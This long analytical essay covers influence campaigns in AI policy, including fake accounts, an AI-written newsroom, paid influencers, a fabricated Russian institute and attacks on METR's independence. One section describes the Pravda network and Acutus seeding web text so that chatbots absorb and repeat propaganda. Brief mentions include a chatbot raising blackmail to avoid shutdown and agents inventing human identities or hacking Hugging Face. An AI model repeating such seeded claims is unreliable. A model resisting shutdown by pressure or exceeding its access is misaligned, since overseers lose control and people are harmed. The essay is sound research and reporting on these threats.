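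OpenAI connected this group to a set of X accounts that had attacked the company. From late 2025, these accounts claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. None of the accounts seems to have posted text written by OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on their behaviour to make the connection. Some of them reposted a message that a Tech and Tariffs user had written with ChatGPT. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. Every account that quoted it looked fake, and all of them were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's involvement.

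This is decent evidence that the accounts worked together, and OpenAI sensibly says only that they were "likely" part of one network. The evidence does not show who directed them, since a company that sells fake engagement could use the same accounts for several customers. OpenAI also found that a Tech and Tariffs account had shared images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but said this was not enough to connect the two operations.

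Neither campaign drew much attention. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category on the Breakout Scale, category one, because most posts got little or no response and no prominent genuine account repeated the data theft claims.

OpenAI was both the target and the investigator. Only OpenAI can see the prompts, and it is the judge of whether its users' data was stolen. It also needs data centres, which it describes in its report as a foundation of American technological leadership, so it gains if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. Outsiders can examine the X posts but have to trust the company about the rest. The finding that the campaigns failed is easier to believe, because a company exaggerating the threat would have had reason to hide it. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant, fake pro-Chinese accounts attacked Lynas, an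 Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, in 2022. This precedent does not depend on OpenAI and makes the motive plausible, but it does not show who ran the accounts OpenAI found.

A fake campaign that persuaded nobody can still be useful to people who want to call genuine protesters fake. Opponents of data centres have already been accused of working for China. In spring 2026, hundreds of people in Utah protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Kevin O'Leary, its lead investor, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government, then said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argues that such accusations go well beyond the evidence and make dissent easier to dismiss.

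### A newsroom without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. On 24 April Model Republic published Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent and that Acutus had no human reporters.

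Acutus had launched less than four months earlier and published 94 articles, on subjects from AI policy to pharmacies and Senate races. It called its work "expert-sourced journalism" but named no editors or writers. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but if humans had written all 94 articles, a detector that wrongly flagged one human article in twenty would have flagged about five, not the 91 that Pangram did.

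The website's code is better evidence, because anyone could inspect it. It contained a form with a box for "AI Background Context", suggested questions for an "AI interviewer" and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Records of how each article was made were also public. In these records, an automated review listed problems for someone to resolve. Typically, the first and last problems were resolved 44 seconds apart, and the article was published ten seconds later. The automated reviewer still rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway.

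Some real experts made the site seem more credible without knowing what it was. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, commented for an Acutus article and then described it on LinkedIn as the work of independent journalists. Anyone who looked up Acutus after getting an email from Chen might have found that post reassuring.

Acutus also used press inquiries to apply pressure. John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, had said on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with the business. A small evaluator that depends on grants and companies' goodwill would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

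The evidence about who was behind Acutus is much weaker. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Acutus had published articles that suited Novus's clients and had quoted Hynes as an expert. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes strict AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the super PAC's main donors.

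Johnston inferred from this that the super PAC appeared to be funding Acutus. But the chain consists of business relationships and includes no payment for the site. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. A public relations firm could have run the site for several clients, one of which wanted AI articles, without the super PAC knowing.

Leading the Future's reply was close to that version. Obsolete, a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, quotes the group as saying that it had not known of Acutus and did not use it. The group said that a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. In the statement, the group denied responsibility but conceded a connection that Johnston had only been able to infer. It did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used Acutus for.

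OpenAI says it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future, has given it no funding or other support, and does not direct its work. It describes Brockman's donations as personal. Critics doubt this because Brockman gave $25 million and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though Lehane says he no longer helps run it. OpenAI's account and its critics' could both be true, since a company can benefit from a group its executives fund without controlling what the group's contractors do.

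Johnston is not a neutral investigator, because the Midas Project campaigns against some of the companies concerned and he believes the same political machine had earlier used an anonymous account to attack him. This matters less for the claim that software wrote the articles, since readers could check the code themselves, than for the claim about funding, which depends on how much weight one gives to a list of clients.

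### An invented extremist

Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers, linked Build American AI, the nonprofit sister organisation of Leading the Future, to two X accounts that seemed opposed to each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and "John Doomer" posed as a menacing person who held that view.

According to Obsolete, the John Doomer account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In other posts, the account compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects, predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their cooling systems.

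Russia's Internet Research Agency was already playing both sides of an argument in May 2016, when it used one Facebook page to call a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston and another to call a counter-protest at the same time. But the John Doomer account also made real critics of AI look dangerous. After the attack on Altman's home, industry figures including Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. If the link to Build American AI is real, some of that rhetoric came from an account connected to the doomers' opponents. There is no evidence that the attacker saw it.

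The link is weakly supported, because Obsolete repeats Lorenz and Johnston's conclusion without explaining how they reached it. "Linked" could mean anything from an employee writing the posts to a contractor running the accounts on its own initiative. Obsolete also quotes no response from Build American AI about the accounts. OpenAI's denial of any affiliation covers both Build American AI and the super PAC. In June, however, the nonprofit's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI also denied being a funder.

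In November, Johnston reported on a much larger network in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*. Thousands of posts praised the chipmaker Nvidia, defended its chief executive during a spy scandal and attacked limits on chip exports. Johnston traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Identifying a network's operator does not identify its customer, and the company praised in the posts is the most obvious suspect but not the only possible one.

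### Paid influencers

A campaign can hire a trusted person instead of inventing one. Influencers already have a history and an audience, and a follower who checks will find that they are real but may not learn that somebody paid for the opinion.

Lorenz wrote in *WIRED* in May 2026 that she discovered one such campaign because its organisers tried to recruit her. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatened Americans.

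Philip Dowdell found a larger set of campaigns by following links. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. Their shortened links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Some promoted Nvidia's sales to China, while others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or supported safety measures.

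Most of the posts gave no hint of payment, but one called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links do not prove that each influencer was paid for each post, but they are much better evidence than similar wording. In January, Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, had suspected coordination because more than a dozen conservative influencers posted much the same objections to a bill on chip exports. Similar wording can also come from like-minded people copying each other, which is a less likely explanation for a tracking code.

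Groups that warn about AI pay creators as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators, required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society, including on jobs.

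The two sides differed mainly in how openly they did this. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discussed their spending with a newspaper, and SciShow's Hank Green spoke about the paid post and said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people. The Inquirer does not say whether every sponsored video carried a label, so viewers may not always have known about the sponsorship. On the industry side, reporters mostly had to uncover the payments. But the two samples are not equivalent, because journalists found one by looking for hidden payments and the other by interviewing people who were happy to talk.

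Disclosure also does not make a video accurate. At the fellowship's closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video he made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video did badly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views without anyone needing to hide who was speaking.

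AI safety groups and their critics now cite each other's funding to dismiss each other's arguments. During a wave of attacks on the safety groups in September 2026, critics called the groups' warnings a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders were promoting the critics, but accepted that many well-funded groups were promoting concern about AI. Knowing who funded a claim about a model's danger is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

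### The International Burke Institute

Unlike a sockpuppet, an invented institute can publish research and have others cite it. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed an operation built around the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel.

The institute's website listed a wide range of experts, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. OpenAI examined 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article, on migration, to Kate Howell, supposedly of the Migration Policy Institute. The accompanying photograph showed a real Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. One of the article's actual authors was Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the names.

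The institute used the copied work as its history. Its original contribution was a "sovereignty index", which measured how independent countries were and generally favoured Russia over the West. The index did not always put Russia first, which made it look more like research. One report said that President Trump had gone to Beijing with the highest score in the world, then accused him of giving away some of America's autonomy.

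Other mistakes exposed the operation. An article on Germany called the country's "traffic-light coalition" of parties the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and a machine translator had apparently left it unchanged. The people using ChatGPT to promote the site wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian.

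OpenAI found that the operators had used ChatGPT for social media posts and some logos, and that its models had not written the articles or the country reports. Some coverage suggested a larger role. According to the summary above Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, complete with papers and an index. Brandt also reports Meta's finding that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Such a paper could turn up in a literature search with no visible connection to the institute.

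A single email to some of the listed experts could have exposed the institute. At least three were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never heard of it. UNICEF also denied being its partner. The institute published an angry statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's report. No named person signed it, and it did not address UNICEF's denial.

OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles on its behalf. OpenAI could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They could have been knowing participants, hired help or people who believed they had joined a real research group.

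Few people saw the institute's posts, although Telegram channels run by the same operation typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category three. That is a small result for so much work, unless the operators were preparing the institute for later use.

A similar front would be easy to set up in AI evaluation. Many genuine evaluators are only a few years old, so a short history would not look suspicious, and journalists like rankings of AI models. A false institute could publish its own safety index, full of copied benchmarks and with a favoured company at the top, without impersonating AISI. Readers could check whether its supposed experts had heard of it, but they would have more trouble checking the scores, because the institute could keep its tests private, as real evaluators do with some of theirs.

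### Material written for chatbots

Some operators may not need human readers. AI assistants learn from text collected from the web, and many also search the web to answer questions. An assistant can pick up a false claim either way and repeat it to a user confidently in its own words.

The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that it published tens of thousands of articles a week, repeating claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources to dominate search results and influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist for the Kremlin, told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

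Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tests chatbots against a list of claims it knows to be false. In July 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated claims from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, 31.75% of the time. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, and some cited Pravda articles as their source.

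NewsGuard asked only about selected falsehoods, which ordinary users might seldom raise, so these figures do not mean that a third of what chatbots said about Ukraine was Russian propaganda. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a product that helps AI companies block such claims. The chatbots it tested are now well out of date.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2025. They found that chatbots seldom repeated Kremlin claims, and did so mainly when reliable sources had written little on the subject, a gap researchers call a "data void". On this view, the volume of propaganda matters less than the shortage of reliable sources.

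Some of NewsGuard's results fit this explanation. When it asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which journalists had covered thoroughly, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. Chatbots did worse with "Jepp Hansen", a Danish pilot whom Russian media falsely reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark had no such F-16 instructor, so there was nothing to find about him before the story appeared. Other researchers found that chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in languages with less reliable material online, such as Finnish and Gaelic.

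The two explanations call for different remedies. If Pravda's websites were the main cause, AI companies could block them. But when NewsGuard tested again in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda and still repeated the same claims from other unreliable sites. If the cause is a gap in accurate text, somebody has to fill it. The operators could also be exploiting such gaps deliberately, in which case both explanations are partly right.

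Some technical safety findings get much more coverage than others. AISI's report on the agents that invented human identities drew press coverage within days, so a chatbot with web access would have found several accounts of it. A footnote about how AISI set up a less dramatic test might appear only in one long English document. A forged secret finding would start with a void, much as Jepp Hansen did, because no genuine source would have mentioned it before the forger did.

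Whoever ran The Wire by Acutus seems to have wanted AI systems to read it. Johnston found that the site gave AI companies' web crawlers generous permissions and included a file for language models that described the site as "independent journalism". A person might notice the missing bylines, but an AI assistant researching a Tennessee bill might accept that description.

If it did, outsiders would have trouble finding out, because chatbots answer in private conversations, without the public view count and replies of a post on X. The Breakout Scale is of little use when investigators cannot see how many people received the claim. Sadeghi also notes that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support their own stories, which brings the claim back into public with a Western company's name attached.

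A lack of information can also lead an AI system to reject something true. Daily News' *Fictional Tweet Claims UK AISI Evaluated Next-Gen AI Models* is an automated page about a post on AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The page calls the post fictional on the grounds that the models do not exist and the post's ID number looks implausibly far in the future. AISI did test both models, in the evaluation where agents invented human identities, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI published its report on 4 August.

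The most likely explanation is that a language model wrote the page without searching the web, and that its training had ended before either model came out. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive, and probably few people read the page. But it gives reasons for its verdict and correctly states that AISI has agreements to test both companies' models, so it reads like a careful fact-check. Another AI system looking for confirmation of AISI's result could find and cite the page.

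## Campaigns against an evaluator's independence

Someone who dislikes an evaluator's finding can try to convince people that the evaluator is corrupt. This takes less technical knowledge than disputing the test. If it works, it casts doubt on everything the evaluator has published or will publish, whereas disputing the test discredits one result at most.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. An honest evaluator warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a warning should raise the official's estimate to 67%, and a second warning from a separate test should raise it to 94%. If a critic persuades the official to ignore the first test, the second still raises the estimate to 67%. Suppose the critic instead persuades the official that there is a 50% chance that someone has bought the evaluator, and that a bought evaluator warns about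 half of all models whether or not they are dangerous. One warning raises the estimate to only 35%, and two raise it to 46%. Further warnings from the same evaluator raise the estimate slowly, because the official has the same doubt about all its tests.

These accusations are also hard to deny because many start from something true. An evaluator that truthfully says it takes no money from AI companies may still have to explain its free computing credits, its donors' investments, and its staff's ties to the industry through marriage.

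### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later they had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), though X counts views and one person can account for several.

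People inside Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

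In the essay, Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators, "such as METR", the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. The head of a leading AI company had now named METR, until then little known outside the field, as a possible watchdog for the whole industry.

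Posts attacking METR and AI safety groups multiplied within days. Many linked METR to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

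To find out who was behind the posts, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 of them. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR, the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and the claim that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time and spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, the super PAC already embarrassed by a vendor's use of the fake newsroom Acutus.

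This is useful evidence that people with a financial interest joined the backlash, but it can't show that they caused it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism of METR came from them. Criticism would also spike suddenly if thousands of people reacted independently to the most widely seen AI story of the year. And several of the groups posted under their own names, which is ordinary lobbying.

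Johnston, of the Midas Project, is also a party to the dispute, but he included facts that weaken his case. Some of the busiest accounts belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, and a few to people on the left who regard talk of AI catastrophe as industry hype.

### Is METR on Anthropic's payroll?

The most damaging accusation came from Bass (2026), a commentator on X who said he had audited Anthropic's finances. On 14 September he wrote of METR, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," and called for a congressional investigation.

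Bass argues that METR and its funders would lose too much if Anthropic failed, but the post contains no evidence of a payment from Anthropic to METR. The argument is based on the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He put them into Good Ventures, a charitable foundation that pays for much of the work on AI safety. Bass says the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

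METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Neither Moskovitz nor Good Ventures is on the donor list, though it is incomplete and ends with "many others".

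Outsiders cannot check all of this. American charities do not generally have to name their donors publicly, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that staff must classify by sensitivity, on a scale that starts at "public". But a false denial would be a serious risk for an organisation that depends entirely on its credibility, and nobody has produced a record of a payment. The claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is false in the ordinary meaning of the words.

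*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A critic who said a few days later that Accenture was on Anthropic's payroll would have been right. But the slogan about the payroll confuses being paid with being dependent. Accenture may depend on Anthropic less than METR does, because it is a huge company with thousands of other clients.

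The weaker claim, that some of METR's donors are also Anthropic investors, is true. The clearest example in the public record is Jaan Tallinn, rather than Moskovitz. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a $548,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, funded by Tallinn. METR's rule against donations from AI companies' employees does not mention investors. The grant is small beside the roughly $17 million that METR was to receive from the Audacious Project, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*.

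The claim that such links influence METR's findings is an inference. For Bass to be right, METR's staff would have to expect a harsh report to lower Anthropic's value, shrink a foundation's budget and so reduce METR's funding. They would then have to let that expectation affect their work. Bass also argues that frightening news about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation. If both arguments are right, a reassuring report protects the value of Anthropic's shares and an alarming one advertises its models, so no finding METR could publish would count as evidence of its honesty.

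METR's conduct since then is modest evidence against the theory. In November, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR publicly disagreed with the company over the early warning threshold and criticised the wording of its risk report. A firm that worked for Anthropic would have had little reason to do either at that time.

### Friends, credits and access

Critics of METR have a stronger case when they focus on personal ties rather than donations. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the organisation that METR grew out of, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Christiano is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation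 ended, but a sceptic could still ask when he and OpenAI began discussing the position.

Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and that people from leading companies are well suited to testing models. Both points are fair, but the conflict of interest remains. METR's head, Beth Barnes, once held shares in OpenAI and has written that she would have sold them sooner if the company had allowed more frequent sales. In 2021, she had pledged to give away 80% of any such equity.

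METR's free computing credits are valuable, as the theft of about $600,000 worth in March showed. METR could not easily replace credits on that scale with donations. Developers can also withdraw their cooperation at any time, which matters more because nobody can buy access to an unreleased model.

METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Although METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page, readers should treat such a summary more as an expert opinion on Anthropic's evidence than as an independent test.

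### Two serious critics

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from an audit.

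Gyges's other objections concern size and power. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. When the embedded arrangement began in October, Anthropic gave desks and equipment to six METR staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could also throw METR out, whereas a bank cannot throw out a government supervisor who asks awkward questions. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore greatly overstated what the arrangement could deliver, even if nobody at METR had personal ties to anyone at Anthropic.

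Gyges's essay makes a more careful argument about funding than Bass's. He notes that METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, and that Coefficient Giving, the main charity distributing Good Ventures' money, funded the programme. He suspects that everyone understood where the $10 million would end up, but says he cannot prove it. He also acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient.

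Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a malicious lie and METR an accomplice for failing to correct it. People at METR had already made points similar to Gyges's. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written when METR was much younger, warns that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. On 25 September METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of auditing was premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make the kind of standard, precise safety claims that anyone could audit, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR would have helped itself by saying this officially on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

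Joe Bak-Coleman focuses more on the structure around METR than on its staff. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and people move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison works as a test of intuition, but his links on tobacco and drugs concern money that came from the companies themselves. One is about an anti-smoking foundation funded by Philip Morris, and the other is about industry-sponsored drug research. Both are more relevant to Accenture's contract than to METR's donors, because Anthropic itself pays Accenture.

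Bak-Coleman's best argument relies on METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Under the policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many people would. But trust can also fall for bad reasons. If independence depended only on what outsiders believed, Bass could have made METR less independent just by persuading enough people of something untrue. The policy avoids this problem by specifying a reasonable person who knows all the details, but few readers of a viral post know them.

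METR has partly conceded the critics' case. In an undated post, Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to limited donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR now refuses such donations, which closes one route for influence but does not address the credits, the friendships or the access.

### Was Coxon's resignation a publicity campaign?

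Opponents of AI safety groups have made the same kind of accusation against Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputes the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened by his own work. Goertzel says that Coxon had feared AI catastrophe long before joining either company and timed his exit with the help of an organised network. He also says that Coxon's fear seems sincere. Someone who held a view before starting a job can still report accurately on what happened there, though audiences might have listened differently if they had known about that view.

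On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) made a more specific claim. It cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with several AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent campaigner, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

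These two allegations differ in importance. A person with 100 million views and no press officer might well accept help with interviews, although denying it would be dishonest. Advance bookings for Soares would mean that professionals knew about the resignation and planned around it, but that claim rests on a single anonymous source. Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* gives the opposite account, that Coxon stumbled into a "powder keg" with no idea what would follow. Both accounts may be partly right, since a firm can arrange television appearances but could hardly have counted on a post spreading that far. Neither affects whether Coxon's warning was correct, and Hubinger and Amodei, who knew the company from the inside, mostly accepted it.

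### The campaign against disinformation researchers

On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online, which had long attacked researchers of online disinformation, turned to AI evaluators. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the "censorship industry", the foundation's name for people who study or police false claims on social media. Its complaints about METR include the chief executive's views on immigration and the funding of RAND, which works with METR and gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither bears on whether METR's tests are accurate, but the earlier dispute over disinformation research shows that a long campaign can harm a small research group.

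In 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington and two other organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership. It looked for false claims about the American election and reported some of them to social media companies, 4,832 links in all by its own account. The companies acted on about 35% of the links, usually by adding a label, and removed 13%. The researchers also counted about 22 million tweets connected with the false stories they had studied. Critics in the press and Congress used this figure to claim that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets, but the figure measured how much people had talked about the stories.

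As with METR, the accusation drew on some facts that deserved scrutiny. The partnership had worked with a federal cybersecurity agency, and an employee of one member organisation had written in an email that the partnership was set up at the agency's request. Stanford said the idea came from students who had interned at the agency. People can be uneasy about officials, academics and technology companies discussing which political posts deserve attention without believing in a conspiracy.

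The House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023. In May, a legal group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller sued the Stanford Internet Observatory and several researchers, accusing them of conspiring with the government to censor people. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case against federal officials, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

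By then the Observatory had shrunk. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. Platformer reported that month that Stanford was dismantling the group after spending millions of dollars on legal defence. Stanford denied this, saying that some work, including child safety research, would continue and that the Observatory's founding grants were running out. The campaign was probably not the only cause. Still, the researchers' side had to pay legal costs long before any court had ruled on their work, and a nonprofit of METR's size could not absorb such costs as easily as Stanford. This outcome was not inevitable, since the University of Washington's team faced many of the same demands and carried on.

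Some researchers had made mistakes that their opponents could use against them. In 2021 a Stanford-led project on vaccine rumours included true stories of side effects in a list of content that platforms might want to consider. Stanford said it had never asked anyone to remove such stories, but grouping them with misinformation was a mistake.

The worst case was Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched in 2017. It followed about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked to Russian influence efforts. Journalists repeatedly cited it as proof that "Russian bots" were pushing some topic. Internal emails published by the journalist Matt Taibbi in 2023 showed that Twitter's staff had worked out which accounts were on the secret list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people, including American conservatives.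 The Alliance replied that it had never said all the accounts were bots or Russian, and that reporters had ignored its caveats, but reporters couldn't check the accounts themselves because the Alliance had kept the list secret.

The Foundation for Freedom Online now says that Hamilton 68 led to the censorship of large numbers of Americans. The emails Taibbi published do little to support that claim, because they show that Twitter's staff distrusted the dashboard. The Foundation links the affair to AI by noting that a researcher who advised an OpenAI programme was once a fellow at the German Marshall Fund. It gives no evidence that the researcher worked on the dashboard, and METR is connected to the story mainly by appearing in the same article.

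### Telling a campaign from criticism

Four questions help separate a disinformation campaign from criticism: Is someone hiding a sponsor? Are the central claims false? Are the critics secretly coordinating? How do they respond to correction? The answers need to be weighed together because honest people make mistakes and many legitimate groups coordinate.

Hidden sponsorship is the most revealing sign, because readers would judge the message differently if they knew who had paid for it. Leading the Future's posts under its own name meet this standard of disclosure, but articles from an invented newsroom mislead readers about their source even if every sentence is true. By the same standard, if DEY. was working for Coxon or for someone who wanted to promote him, he should have said so.

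Coordination is harder to judge. Similar wording, like that of the influencers Johnston wrote about in January, is weak evidence of it, and so is a burst of posts after a big news story. Shared payment links or draft messages are much stronger evidence. Open coordination, such as a petition signed by AI researchers, is not deceptive.

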